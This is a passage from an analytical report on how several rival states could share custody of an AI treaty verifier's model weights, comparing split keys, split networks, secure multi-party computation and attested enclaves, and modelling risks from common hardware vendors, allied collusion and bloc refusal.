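Lower thresholds weaken the protection further. If each state holds different layers, all the states have to take part. In a 5-of-9 scheme, where any five of nine states are enough, the states would need to hold overlapping parts, as in Shamir's padlock puzzle. The network would have 126 parts, one for each group of four states that must be kept out, and each state would hold 70 parts. Four states working together would lack only one part, less than 1% of the network. Martic and colleagues tested something close to this by removing one layer or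 block at a time.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, make it harder to collect matching parts by continually changing them. Suppose one party's layer multiplies its input by 6 and the next party's multiplies by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The two parties pick a random number, such as 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 to get 30, and the second divides its weight by 5 to get 0.4, so together they still multiply by 12. A thief who took the first part before the change and the second part after it would get 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 instead of 12, so the stolen parts don't work together.

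In a real network the random number is a large matrix. With a model of about a billion weights and a new matrix every 30 seconds, the method added about 3% to the running time and 10% to the memory the chips needed. Rebuilding a working model from mismatched parts took at least 60% of the computation needed to train it from scratch. That is better than 40%, but *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) had set a stricter standard, that extracting a model should take more computation than training a new one.

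The method works against a thief who breaks into one state after another, much as Shamir's advice to replace shares does, but not against a group that holds every part at once. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the machines, which is reasonable for thousands of volunteers but not for nine governments. They also simulated the system on a single machine.

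The method has two further weaknesses that matter to a treaty verifier. An attacker who sees the same input pass through the network before and after several changes can work out how to match the parts. Long and colleagues think this attack is impractical, but inspectors who reused a standard set of test questions would provide those repeated inputs. The method also prevents anyone from inspecting the whole model, which states would presumably want to do before trusting it, since each state could quietly alter its own layers.

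### Computing without reassembling the weights

Multi-party computation, which Multichain's signers used, can also run a model. The states hold shares of every weight and every input and calculate with them. Addition is easy because each state adds its own shares, but multiplication requires random numbers prepared in advance.

Take a weight of 7 and an input of 4, again modulo 11. A dealer picks random numbers P = 3 and Q = 9, whose product is 27, or 5, and splits all of these between two states:

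| | State A's share | State B's share | Total (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Input | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| P | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| P × Q | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each state subtracts its share of P from its share of the weight and tells the other the result. The two results add up to 4, the weight minus P. They do the same with the input and Q and get 6. Neither state knows P or Q, so these two numbers give nothing away. But the states now know that

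weight × input = (P + 4) × (Q + 6) = PQ + 4Q + 6P + 24.

Working modulo 11, State A computes this from its own shares and gets 2 + 4 + 48 + 24 = 78, or 1. State B leaves out the 24 term and gets 3 + 32 + 36 = 71, or 5. The two results add up to 6, which is 7 × 4 = 28 modulo 11, though neither state ever had the weight.

A large model needs a huge number of these multiplications, and the steps between them, which involve comparing numbers, are even slower. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, reports that an early three-party system took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. Newer systems are much faster. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on 128 tokens in about three seconds, using 2.4 gigabytes of traffic and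 37 gigabytes of one-time keys.

BERT-large has about 340 million weights, and Kimi K3 has roughly 8,000 times as many. If running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, a model of that size would take about six years to read a million tokens of evidence in such short pieces. Inspectors could use more machines and wait longer than a chatbot's users, but not enough to make this practical. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that adding parties also slows the computation, even without network delay. Nine parties is not too many in principle, since *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested between 11 and 63.

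This is the only one of the five designs in which readable weights need not exist anywhere while the model runs. But Ma and colleagues assume that their two servers do not collude and that both follow the protocol. The dealer is also a risk. In the example, the dealer knows that P is 3, so if either state passes the published 4 to the dealer, the dealer can add the two numbers and get the weight. Real systems have to generate the random numbers without anyone learning them.

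### Releasing the key only to an attested enclave

In the last design, the states again split a key, but they send their shares only to a secure enclave that has shown them, through attestation, which program it is running. Each state checks that the program matches the version they all reviewed, then encrypts its share so that only that enclave can open it. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes how parties around the world can send data to one enclave in this way. Once k shares arrive, the enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights, runs the approved program and sends out only the verdict.

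This is much faster than joint computation, and if the chip works as promised, nobody can copy the weights, change the program or run it alone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still called the use of enclaves for shared governance hypothetical. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state, and the interposer attacks of 2025 support that doubt.

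A sturdier version might use the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. The enclosure would erase its secrets if anybody tampered with it. Weights could leave the chip only in encrypted form, and only other specified chips could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

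A mathematical proof that the agreed model produced a given answer would reduce the need to trust a chip. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that such proofs still took enormous amounts of computation in early 2025 and did not keep a model's architecture secret.

### Where the shares meet

| Design | Readable weights while the model runs | What an attacker needs at that point | Main cost |
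|---|---|---|---|
| Split key | On one machine | Access to that machine | Almost none |
| Split weights | On one machine | Access to that machine | Storage |
| Split network | Each state has its own layers | Every part, or some parts and enough computing power to rebuild the rest | Small delays, no inspection of the whole |
| Joint computation | Nowhere | k dishonest states, or one state and the dealer | Far too slow for large models |
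| Attested enclave | Inside one protected system | A way to break the chip | Trust in the chip maker |

An AI chip normally needs decrypted weights to run a model, so splitting the stored key controls who can start the model but not who can copy it once it is running.

The protection from splitting a key depends heavily on how often the model runs. If inspectors use it one day a month, the weights are readable only 12 days a year. A model that answers questions all day has weights that are always readable, so splitting its key protects little more than the backups.

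Whoever trained the model had all the weights in one place and could have kept a copy, which splitting the weights afterwards doesn't remove. The states could avoid this by splitting the network from the start of training. Long and colleagues trained small models that way, which took 1.6% more time, though nobody has shown that it works for a very large model across hostile governments.

Even if custody of the weights were perfect, a state that asked the model enough questions could use its answers to train an imitation, so the states would need to agree on how many questions each may ask.

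### How stolen weights differ from stolen funds

The theft of AI weights can go unnoticed because copying them leaves the original in place. One state could practise against its own copy of the verifier while the original keeps working and the other states keep relying on it. When money is stolen from a bridge, someone eventually finds it missing, although that took six days at Ronin.

Stolen money can sometimes be frozen, returned or repaid, as some was after the Multichain, Liquid and Ronin thefts. No issuer can freeze a stolen copy of a model's weights, and a thief who returns one copy may keep another. If the states learn of the theft, their only real remedy is to retire the model and train a different one.

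Changing the key doesn't help much either, because a new key protects only the copies that nobody has taken, and a decrypted copy can be used without any key.

In one respect, weights are harder to steal. Ronin's attacker needed only five signatures, which are tiny, whereas a weights thief needs k shares and the encrypted file, or the decrypted weights. A file of several terabytes takes time to move, so a strict limit on outgoing data can slow the thief down:

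| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 47 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 32 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 9 years |

Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor that data centre closely. A limit of ten kilobytes per second on data leaving the data centre would still allow more than 1,000 words a second, far more than a verifier needs to report its findings. The limit also has to cover what people carry out, because 2.8 terabytes of weights fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards, and a thief could halve the file by rounding the weights.

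The limit works only while the encrypted file stays in a few places. If every state keeps its own copy so that no host can withhold it, four states in a 5-of-9 scheme could let a fifth decrypt its copy by sending it just 32 bytes each. Keeping the file in one place makes the limit useful again, but lets the host withhold the file from the others. Splitting the weights themselves avoids this choice, because each state has to send a full 2.8 terabytes for its share to be of use.

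### Who has proposed shared control

No published design appears to assign shares of a model's weights to named rival states. The closest is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which names the United States and eight of its allies (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) as founding members. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. China could join, but not as a founder, because the author presumes the United States would refuse.

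Under one proposal, nine founding states would each hold part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt. The threshold is therefore six of nine, so any four founders could block decryption. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with footnotes, suggests Shamir's method. Its author calls the proposal a work in progress and has since become more hesitant about such a project.

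Forethought wants to split the weights in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. But half the project's computing power would be in the United States. If the model was running there, its weights would already be readable, so it would be too late for the other founders to withhold their shares. The kill switches that Forethought would give all the founders might help more, as long as the United States had not disconnected them or copied the weights. A variant lets each founder own some of the chips and destroy them if others break the agreement, but destroying chips wouldn't recover copied weights either.

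Other proposals would have states share an AI project rather than a decryption key. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that cannot easily compete alone. Uppsala University (2026) suggests that a few countries start by sharing costs, access and major decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an American-led project with allies, and an agreement that would deny advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation. Partners in any such project would still have to decide where to keep the weights and who could decrypt them.

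The flexHEG proposals include rivals, but they mostly concern control of chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could set the rules that chips enforce, or that large training runs could require several states' approval. A leading state could also let a rival use its model privately on sealed chips, but the rival could not copy or change it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that breaking a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

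Aarne and Petrie also expect major states to insist on a veto over the rules. In a k-of-n vote, the other states could combine against one that cannot block a decision by itself, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only it uses. Their preferred design requires every approver to sign each new set of rules. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the existing ones, so that one state couldn't hold up the whole system.

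The same approach could suit a shared verifier. Every major state would have to approve a change to the model, but a majority could keep the agreed version running. The accused state could then block a new verifier but not switch off the old one.

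## How split custody of weights could fail through vendors, hardware and blocs

Suppose nine states adopt the split-key design for a shared treaty verifier. Each state holds one key share and a copy of the encrypted weights, and any five states can release the key. Four of the states are allies, three form a rival bloc and two are unaligned. The allies and the unaligned states store their shares in hardware security modules (HSMs) from one maker, a company in an allied country, while the rival bloc builds its own devices. This example and its probabilities are invented.

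If each state had an independent 5% risk of compromise, an attacker's chance of getting five shares would be about 1 in 30,000. Now add a 1% chance of a flaw that opens all six devices from the common maker. The flaw yields one share more than an attacker needs, so the total risk is

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000033 ≈ 1.003%,

or about 300 times the independent figure. The effective threshold is one.

Better guards would hardly change this. If every state cut its own risk from 5% to 1%, the total would still be 1%, because nearly all of it comes from the maker. The number of states that buy from that maker matters much more:

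| States using the common maker | Chance of theft | Compared with nine independent states |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 1.003% | 300 times |
| Four | 0.23% | 70 times |
| Three | 0.036% | 11 times |
| Two | 0.007% | 2 times |

The maker's government could order the flaw deliberately, as the CIA and BND did at Crypto AG. In the example, that government is one of the allies, who already hold four shares, and opening the two unaligned states' devices would give them six. Someone who checked the alliance and the vendor separately would find the allies one share short and might not notice that a vendor in one of their own countries could supply it.

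### Who could supply the fifth share

Without the maker's help, the allies need a share from one more state. Ronin's attacker was in the same position after breaking into Sky Mavis, holding four signatures and needing one more from the other five validators. If each of the other five states has a 5% chance of giving up its share, the allies have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, chance of getting a fifth share. If the chance is 20% for each of the two unaligned states, the total rises to 45%.

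Governments already compete for other states' votes on the United Nations Security Council. Ten of its 15 seats rotate among countries on two-year terms, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that when a country joins the council, its US aid rises by 59% and its UN aid by 8%. The effect is larger in years with important diplomatic events. The United States therefore seems to pay for influence over temporary members, though the rise in aid does not show how many votes changed as a result.

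A key share could be worth more than a vote, because the allies would have to win a new vote for each resolution, while a fifth share would let them decrypt the weights once and keep them. But an unaligned state that held out for a high price would know that the allies could go to the other unaligned state. It might even sell for that reason, since refusing would not keep the weights safe if the other state agreed.

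Allies can also threaten to withhold something a state needs. US export restrictions have limited Nvidia's supplies to China, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). An unaligned state that trains its own models on imported chips might find it hard to refuse a request from the government that licenses the chips' export.

Spying is the remaining option, and it also has a precedent at the Security Council. In early 2003 the United States and Britain wanted the council to back a war against Iraq. CBS News' *U.S. Snooped On U.N. Members* describes a secret memo, dated 31 January, about a "surge" in NSA surveillance of members whose votes could be critical. According to the news programme Democracy Now!, the targets were the delegations of Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, and the NSA was intercepting delegates' phone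 calls and emails at home and at work. Frank Koza, the NSA official who wrote the memo, wanted to know how they planned to vote and what their "alliances/ dependencies" were, which would help anyone trying to change their minds.

The effort did not secure enough support, and the United States and Britain dropped the resolution in March 2003 without a vote. This is some evidence that undecided states can resist a superpower, but the allies in the example have an easier task. The resolution's supporters had four votes, their own and those of Spain and Bulgaria, so they needed five of the six undecided members. If each of the six had an even chance of giving way, the chance of getting at least five would have been 11%, compared with 98% for getting at least one. France had also threatened a veto, so even nine votes might not have been enough.

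A delegate also has to vote in public, whereas a spy could copy a state's 32-byte share without the state knowing. So a state that had refused every offer might still supply the fifth share.

The four allies might not act together. The governments that froze Russia's reserves acted almost in unison, but they have never agreed to confiscate the money. If each ally had an independent 80% chance of joining a secret decryption, all four would join only 41% of the time. But allies talk to each other before deciding, so their choices are unlikely to be independent, and a planner who counts them as four separate holders takes a risk for little benefit. By the same reasoning, the nine founders of Forethought's proposed AGI project, all of them allies, might count as only one independent holder.

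### How few suppliers there are

Six states need not buy the same HSM. ABI Research's *HSM Convergence Accelerating to Deliver a US$229 Million Service-Based Market Opportunity* lists ten leading makers, from the United States, France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil and China. ABI Research's *Utimaco, Thales, and Futurex are Leaders* ranks those three companies highest, and Thales' *Hardware Security Modules Market Data Overview* (2026) cites ABI Research as naming Thales the leader in worldwide shipments. Sansec is the only Chinese maker on ABI Research's list, but MarketPublishers' *Global Hardware Security Module Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) includes three other Chinese companies, Westone, Keyou and Beijing Dean, among the major manufacturers.

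A state could even store its share without an HSM until it needs to use it. A 32-byte share is 64 characters in hexadecimal, which fits on a slip of paper in a safe.

The states have much less choice about the hardware that runs the model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The five designers in its *AI Chip Sales* database, which also include AMD and Huawei, together supply the large majority. Epoch has to estimate these figures because the companies do not consistently publish their sales.

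Most chip designers pay another company to make their chips, and the contract chipmaking market is even more concentrated. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports TSMC's share of that market, using data from the research firm TrendForce. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, gives the shares of its nearest rivals from the same data. These figures cover all kinds of chips, so they may understate TSMC's hold on the most advanced ones.

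Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. All of them except Meta rent computers to others.

| What the states need | Main suppliers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for shares | About ten leading HSM makers in seven countries | Sansec, Westone, Keyou, Beijing Dean |
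| AI chips | Nvidia, over 60% of world computing power | Huawei, 28% of chips shipped in China |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% | SMIC 5.4% |
| Hosting | Five American companies, 71% of world computing power | Chinese companies, just over 5% |

Hosting is a smaller obstacle than the figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the Chinese share comes to about a million H100 equivalents. A model with 2.8 trillion one-byte weights would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. A working service would need more, but several of the nine states could presumably host the verifier themselves.

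They would still need someone else's chips, though China is the most likely exception. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to figures from the market research company IDC reported by TechNode. The five largest Chinese makers together had 47% of the market against Nvidia's 34%, and ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) also reports that local makers had overtaken Nvidia. Nvidia was still the largest single supplier by number of chips, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that it still dominates the training of the most advanced models.

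A Chinese chip would free the rival bloc from relying on Nvidia, but all nine states have to trust the one machine that runs the verifier. If that machine uses Nvidia's chips with an Intel processor, it depends on Nvidia's design, Intel's enclave and TSMC's factories. If each had an independent 1% chance of introducing a back door or a serious flaw, the chance that at least one did would be almost 3%. Adding shareholders would not reduce this risk, because all the shares are brought together on that machine. Using Huawei's chips would leave the same problem, but the allies would then be relying on a rival's supplier.

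The states could run the model on two machines, one from each side's suppliers, and accept a verdict only if both machines gave it. If each machine had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker's chance of forging a verdict on both would be 0.25%. But the weights would be readable in two places, so the chance that someone could copy them would rise from 5% to 9.75%.

Scher and Thiergart regard the narrow chip supply chain as useful because fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The small number of factories would also leave a saboteur fewer places to consider for altering the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that states might try to plant back doors during production, and assume that opponents may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

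The flexHEG proposal has the same tension. Petrie and colleagues want the mechanism on each chip to act as a trusted third party between states that will not open their data centres to each other. It could be more neutral than any human inspector, but every state that relied on it would depend on the same designers and manufacturer, and would be exposed to any mistake they made.

### Links outside the list of devices

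Even nine states that bought their devices from nine different makers could have other dependencies in common. The treaty office might hire one firm to install all the devices, since that would be cheaper and would let the office certify them to one standard. An installer who copied the shares, or added a transmitter like the ones in the tampered Ledger wallets, could then get all nine shares.

In the example, one maker's software updates reach six states at once. The devices accept anything the maker has signed, so whoever controls its signing process could compromise them without finding a flaw. Refusing updates doesn't solve the problem either, as THORChain found with its old library.

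An auditor hired to reduce the risk could increase it without ever holding a share. After inspecting all nine sites, the auditor would have notes on where each device is, who guards it and what was wrong with it. Suppose these files have a 1 in 50 chance of leaking, and a leak raises each state's risk from 5% to 30%. An attacker with the files would then have a 9.9% chance of getting five shares. The auditor therefore adds about 0.2 percentage points to the total risk, which is 60 times what the total would be if the states' risks were independent at 5% each.

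States that guard their shares perfectly can still approve a release they should refuse. For example, the four allies and one unaligned state might all rely on one ally's satellite images to decide whether an emergency justifies releasing the key. Someone who could forge those images would get all five to approve in good faith, by the same method as KelpDAO's attackers.

Allies also share secrets on purpose. The Nation's *Remember When NSA Surveillance Was Used to Help Launch the Iraq War?* recounts how Katharine Gun, who worked for a British intelligence agency, leaked Koza's memo and so revealed another government's operation. She wanted to expose the surveillance, but a foreign spy in her job could have read the same memo. If the four allies tell each other how they protect their shares, an attacker can learn how all four do it by getting into the one with the weakest security.

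### When a bloc refuses

The failures so far involve states or attackers getting too many shares, but the verifier is equally useless if too few states will release theirs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues more generally that sharing control of a system has no value if the parties shut down their parts too often.

Suppose each bloc decides as one, and each bloc and each unaligned state independently has a 10% chance of refusing any given request to run the model. With a threshold of five, a request fails when at least five of the nine states refuse. The allies can block it with one other state, and the rival bloc can block it with both unaligned states. The chance that a request fails is 2.8%, compared with 0.09% if all nine states decided independently.

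The table shows how the risks change with the threshold. The allies' chance assumes that they are already working together and that each outside state has a 5% chance of giving in. The outsider's chance combines the 1% chance of a flaw in the six devices with the chance of separate break-ins.

| Shares needed | Allies' chance of getting the rest | Outsider's chance of theft | Chance that a request fails | Who can block alone |
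|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.003% | 2.8% | No bloc |
| 6 | 2.3% | 1.0001% | 11.7% | The allies |
| 7 | 0.12% | 0.14% | 19.0% | Either bloc |
| 8 | 0.003% | 0.007% | 19.8% | Either bloc, or the unaligned states together |
| 9 | 0.00003% | 0.0001% | 34.4% | Any state |

A compromise threshold of six makes the allies' task ten times harder but barely reduces the risk from the vendor, because the flaw still opens exactly six devices. It also gives the allies a veto that the rival bloc lacks, so that bloc would be unlikely to sign such a treaty.

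With a threshold of seven, the flaw alone no longer allows a theft, and the risk of theft is about a seventh of the risk at five. But requests fail about seven times as often, and each bloc can now prevent any inspection of its own members, which are the inspections the treaty exists for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* defines shared model governance as an arrangement where the model runs only if all parties agree, which here means nine of nine. That definition suits companies pooling money to train a model better than it suits states that expect to accuse each other.

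Blocs do not increase the share of blocked requests at every threshold. When eight of the nine states must approve, independent states with the same 10% chance of refusing would block 22.5% of requests, slightly more than the 19.8% in the table. Two refusals are enough to block a request at that threshold, and when states refuse together, their refusals affect fewer requests.

Technical failures can also block access to the model, and changing the threshold doesn't solve this well. If a faulty update erased all six devices from the common maker, only the rival bloc's three shares would be left. With any threshold above three, nobody could ever decrypt the weights again unless the other states had kept copies. A threshold of three would avoid this, but it would have let the rival bloc decrypt the weights alone from the start.

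Whether refusal or theft is worse depends on what the treaty does when the verifier is unavailable. A refusal is visible, the other states can object, and the refusing bloc can change its mind. Copying the model may go unnoticed and cannot be undone. This favours a threshold of seven if the states can check compliance in other ways in the meantime. If the treaty lapses whenever an inspection fails, either bloc could end it by refusing, and five may be the better choice despite the risk of theft.

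### Does rivalry keep the holders apart?

Advocates of joint custody can fairly say that thefts from bridges reveal little about rival governments. Axie DAO let a partner sign on its behalf to save on fees, but a government would not do that for a rival. Rival states' intelligence services already watch each other, and a state that caught others secretly pooling shares would gain a lot by exposing them, whereas bridge operators had little reason to look. Petrie and colleagues describe major states as reluctant to accept significant regulation without credible assurances that their competitors will do the same, and such states would examine a custody scheme closely before joining it.

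Rivalry can also lead states to use different suppliers. The Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto AG. More recently, American restrictions reduced Nvidia's chip shipments to China, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more. If this continues, the two blocs may soon have hardly any chip suppliers in common, even without a treaty requiring it.

Sceptics can reply that suspicious states avoid only the dependencies they know about. India and Pakistan distrusted each other and still bought their cipher machines from the same company. Even after years of export controls, Nvidia supplied a third of the AI chips that China bought in the first half of 2026. Rivalry also doesn't make allies independent of one another, or help an unaligned state decide which supplier to avoid.

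Rivals are also much more dangerous attackers than a bridge usually faces. Bridge thieves were mostly outsiders, but in a custody scheme some of the shareholders would be trying to get the others' shares, with far larger budgets and several years to do it. Suppose rivalry removed the common maker but made each state a more tempting target. Once each state's own risk rose above about 17%, the scheme would be less safe than it was with the common maker and a 5% risk per state. At 20%, the chance of theft would be about 2%, twice the original figure.

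Both arguments can hold for different members of the same scheme. The three states of the rival bloc resemble the countries that built their own cipher machines, and the unaligned states resemble Crypto AG's customers. Rivalry probably keeps the two blocs from helping each other. But the allies need only one unaligned state, so the scheme's security depends mainly on the two unaligned states, which rivalry protects least.

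The most direct evidence would be inventories of what rival governments use to protect their most secret keys, down to the chips and code libraries. Market figures mostly cover commercial purchases, and a government may choose quite different products for its secrets. If two rivals' inventories had nothing in common, the 1% vendor risk would largely disappear for that pair.

It would also help to know whether intelligence services obtain a well-defended rival's keys nearer 5% or 20% of the time. The Crypto AG histories are not enough to estimate this because they cover one very successful operation, against customers who were mostly weaker than the Soviet Union. An agency's full record, including failures, would be much more useful, but no government is likely to publish one.

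We lack evidence on how often aid or pressure changes the decisions of the unaligned states. Kuziemko and Werker measured how much aid the United States gave to council members. Comparing how those members voted before and after the money arrived would be better evidence, although a council vote is still an imperfect guide to whether a government would secretly hand over a key.

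## Rules and tests for independent shareholders

In the nine-state example, one maker's devices held six of the nine shares, and the allies needed only one more share to open the file. Raising the threshold helps, but a threshold gives every share the same weight, whoever holds it. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, from the Cryptobern research group at the University of Bern, calls the usual approach "safety by numbers" and points out that it works only if members fail independently. Instead of setting a threshold, a treaty can specify which combinations of states may open the file.

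### Rules about combinations

Cryptographers call the list of combinations that may recover a secret an access structure. Thresholds can't produce every access structure, even if some people hold more shares than others. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) proves this with four people, A, B, C and D. A and B should be able to recover the secret together, and so should C and D, but no other pair should. Suppose a threshold scheme could do this. A and B together reach the threshold, so at least one of them holds at least half the threshold. The same is true of C and D. The larger holders from the two pairs can then reach the threshold together, which the rule forbids.

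In 1987 Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed how to build a scheme for any list of permitted groups, as long as adding people to a permitted group leaves it permitted. Roughly, the dealer splits the secret separately for each permitted group. Benaloh and Leichter note that the number of pieces each person holds can then grow as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of people.

The rule "five shares, with at least one from each bloc" forbids only seven of the 126 ways to choose five of the nine states. Six of the forbidden groups consist of allies and unaligned states, and one combines the rival bloc with both unaligned states. Splitting the key separately for each of the 119 permitted groups would leave each state with at most 69 numbers of 32 bytes, which is little to store.

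Benaloh and Leichter's own method is shorter because it follows the wording of the rule. Where the rule has "and", the dealer picks numbers that add up to the secret. With a key of 7, modulo 11:

1. The dealer picks three numbers that add up to 7, such as 2, 9 and 7 (18, or 7 modulo 11).
2. The dealer splits the 2 among all nine states with an ordinary 5-of-9 scheme.
3. Every ally gets the 9.
4. Every member of the rival bloc gets the 7.

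Five states that include a member of each bloc can recover all three numbers. The allies and the unaligned states together know only the 2 and the 9. The missing number, and therefore the key, could be anything from 0 to 10. Each member of a bloc stores two numbers, and each unaligned state stores one.

Some rules have no short wording and can require very large shares. *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures* (Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues, 2019) reduced the worst-case share size for n shareholders from nearly 2ⁿ to about 2 to the power 0.892n, which is still enormous for a large group. A treaty with nine members and a few clauses would never come near that limit.

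Alpos and Cachin (2022) argued for such rules in *Do Not Trust in Numbers*. In *Distributed Protocols with Threshold and General Trust Assumptions*, Alpos (2023) reports that recovering a secret with a scheme that supports them took up to twice as long as with Shamir's method when both used the same threshold, and longer with complicated rules. Checking a single share was sometimes faster. He concludes that practical rules cause no significant loss of efficiency.

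The scheme itself has to enforce the rule, which WazirX's wallet did not do.

### The veto

The rule makes theft harder because an attacker who exploits the common maker's flaw still gets six shares but now also needs one from the rival bloc. It also stops the allies from getting their fifth share from an unaligned state. This table compares four rules. The theft column uses the earlier figures of a 5% risk for each state and 1% for the maker. The allies' column assumes a 20% chance that each unaligned state gives in and a 5% chance that each rival does. Each bloc and each unaligned state has a 10% chance of refusing a request.

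| Rule | Outsider's chance of theft | Allies' chance of getting the rest | Chance that a request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | 1.003% | 45% | 2.8% |
| Five, at least one from each bloc | 0.15% | 14% | 19% |
| Five, at least two from each bloc | 0.009% | 0.7% | 19% |
| Any seven | 0.14% | 0.8% | 19% |

Requiring two from each bloc is clearly better than requiring one, provided each bloc decides as a unit. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons 1990) gives almost the same example, an imagined treaty that required the agreement of two members of a Russian team and two of an American one. Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons.

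But the failure rate rises from 2.8% to 19% once the rule mentions the blocs, because either bloc can then stop every request. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* describes the parties to such a treaty as unable to substitute for one another. If no other state can stand in for the rival bloc, no request can succeed without it. Rewording the rule can't avoid this, because however the nine states are divided into two sides, either one side can act alone or the other can block it. A treaty that stops the allies and the unaligned states from acting together without the rival bloc therefore gives that bloc a veto.

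*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) studies how to keep copies of data consistent and available when some of the servers holding them may behave arbitrarily. Work in this field starts from a fail-prone system, a list of the sets of members that might fail together. In a key scheme, no set on the list should be able to open the file, and the remaining members should be able to open it without that set. No rule can meet both conditions if two sets on the list together include every member.

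In the nine-state example, the maker's six customers might fail together, and the other three states, the rival bloc, might refuse together. These two groups include all nine states, so no rule can both protect the weights from the maker's flaw and keep the verifier running when the rival bloc refuses. The treaty has to change which states buy from which makers.

If one unaligned state buys from another maker, the states fall into three groups by maker, and it becomes possible to let any two complete groups open the file. However, the state that switched would be a group by itself with as much weight as a bloc, so either side would only have to win over that state to open the file.

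A larger membership makes it easier to plan for members that fail together. Alpos describes a system of 16 computers in four locations, running four operating systems, with one computer for each combination. It can survive if one whole location and every computer running one operating system fail at once, a total of seven computers. With a simple threshold, the same kind of system tolerates only five failures. Nine states can't easily arrange themselves this way, because allies tend to buy from the same suppliers.

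### Measuring shared causes

A list of possible joint failures doesn't show how likely they are. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face a similar problem, because a reactor may have several emergency pumps that one maintenance mistake could disable together. In the 1970s Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to allow for this, the beta-factor model. It splits each component's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest is independent. For a k-of-n key scheme, the chance of theft is

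P = βp + (1 − βp) × P′,

where P′ is the usual formula for independent shareholders, each with a risk of (1 − β)p. For a 5-of-9 scheme with p = 5%:

| β | Chance of theft | Compared with independent shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0033% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.0083% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 0.053% | 16 times |
| 10% | 0.50% | 150 times |

Nuclear risk studies have often used a β of around 10% where they had no better data. Extra shareholders can't reduce the βp term, which is below the independent risk only if β is less than 0.07%, or about one compromise in 1,500.

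Nobody could confirm such a small figure for keys, because thefts of government keys are rare and both the victims and the thieves usually keep them secret. Power plants, by contrast, have many similar pumps, and their operators record the failures.

The model also assumes that a shared cause affects everyone, but in the example the maker's flaw accounts for about 17% of the risk to each of its six customers and none of the risk to the rival bloc. More detailed models use separate figures for causes that affect two, three or more components, but they need even more data.

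Software offers better evidence on whether separate designs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

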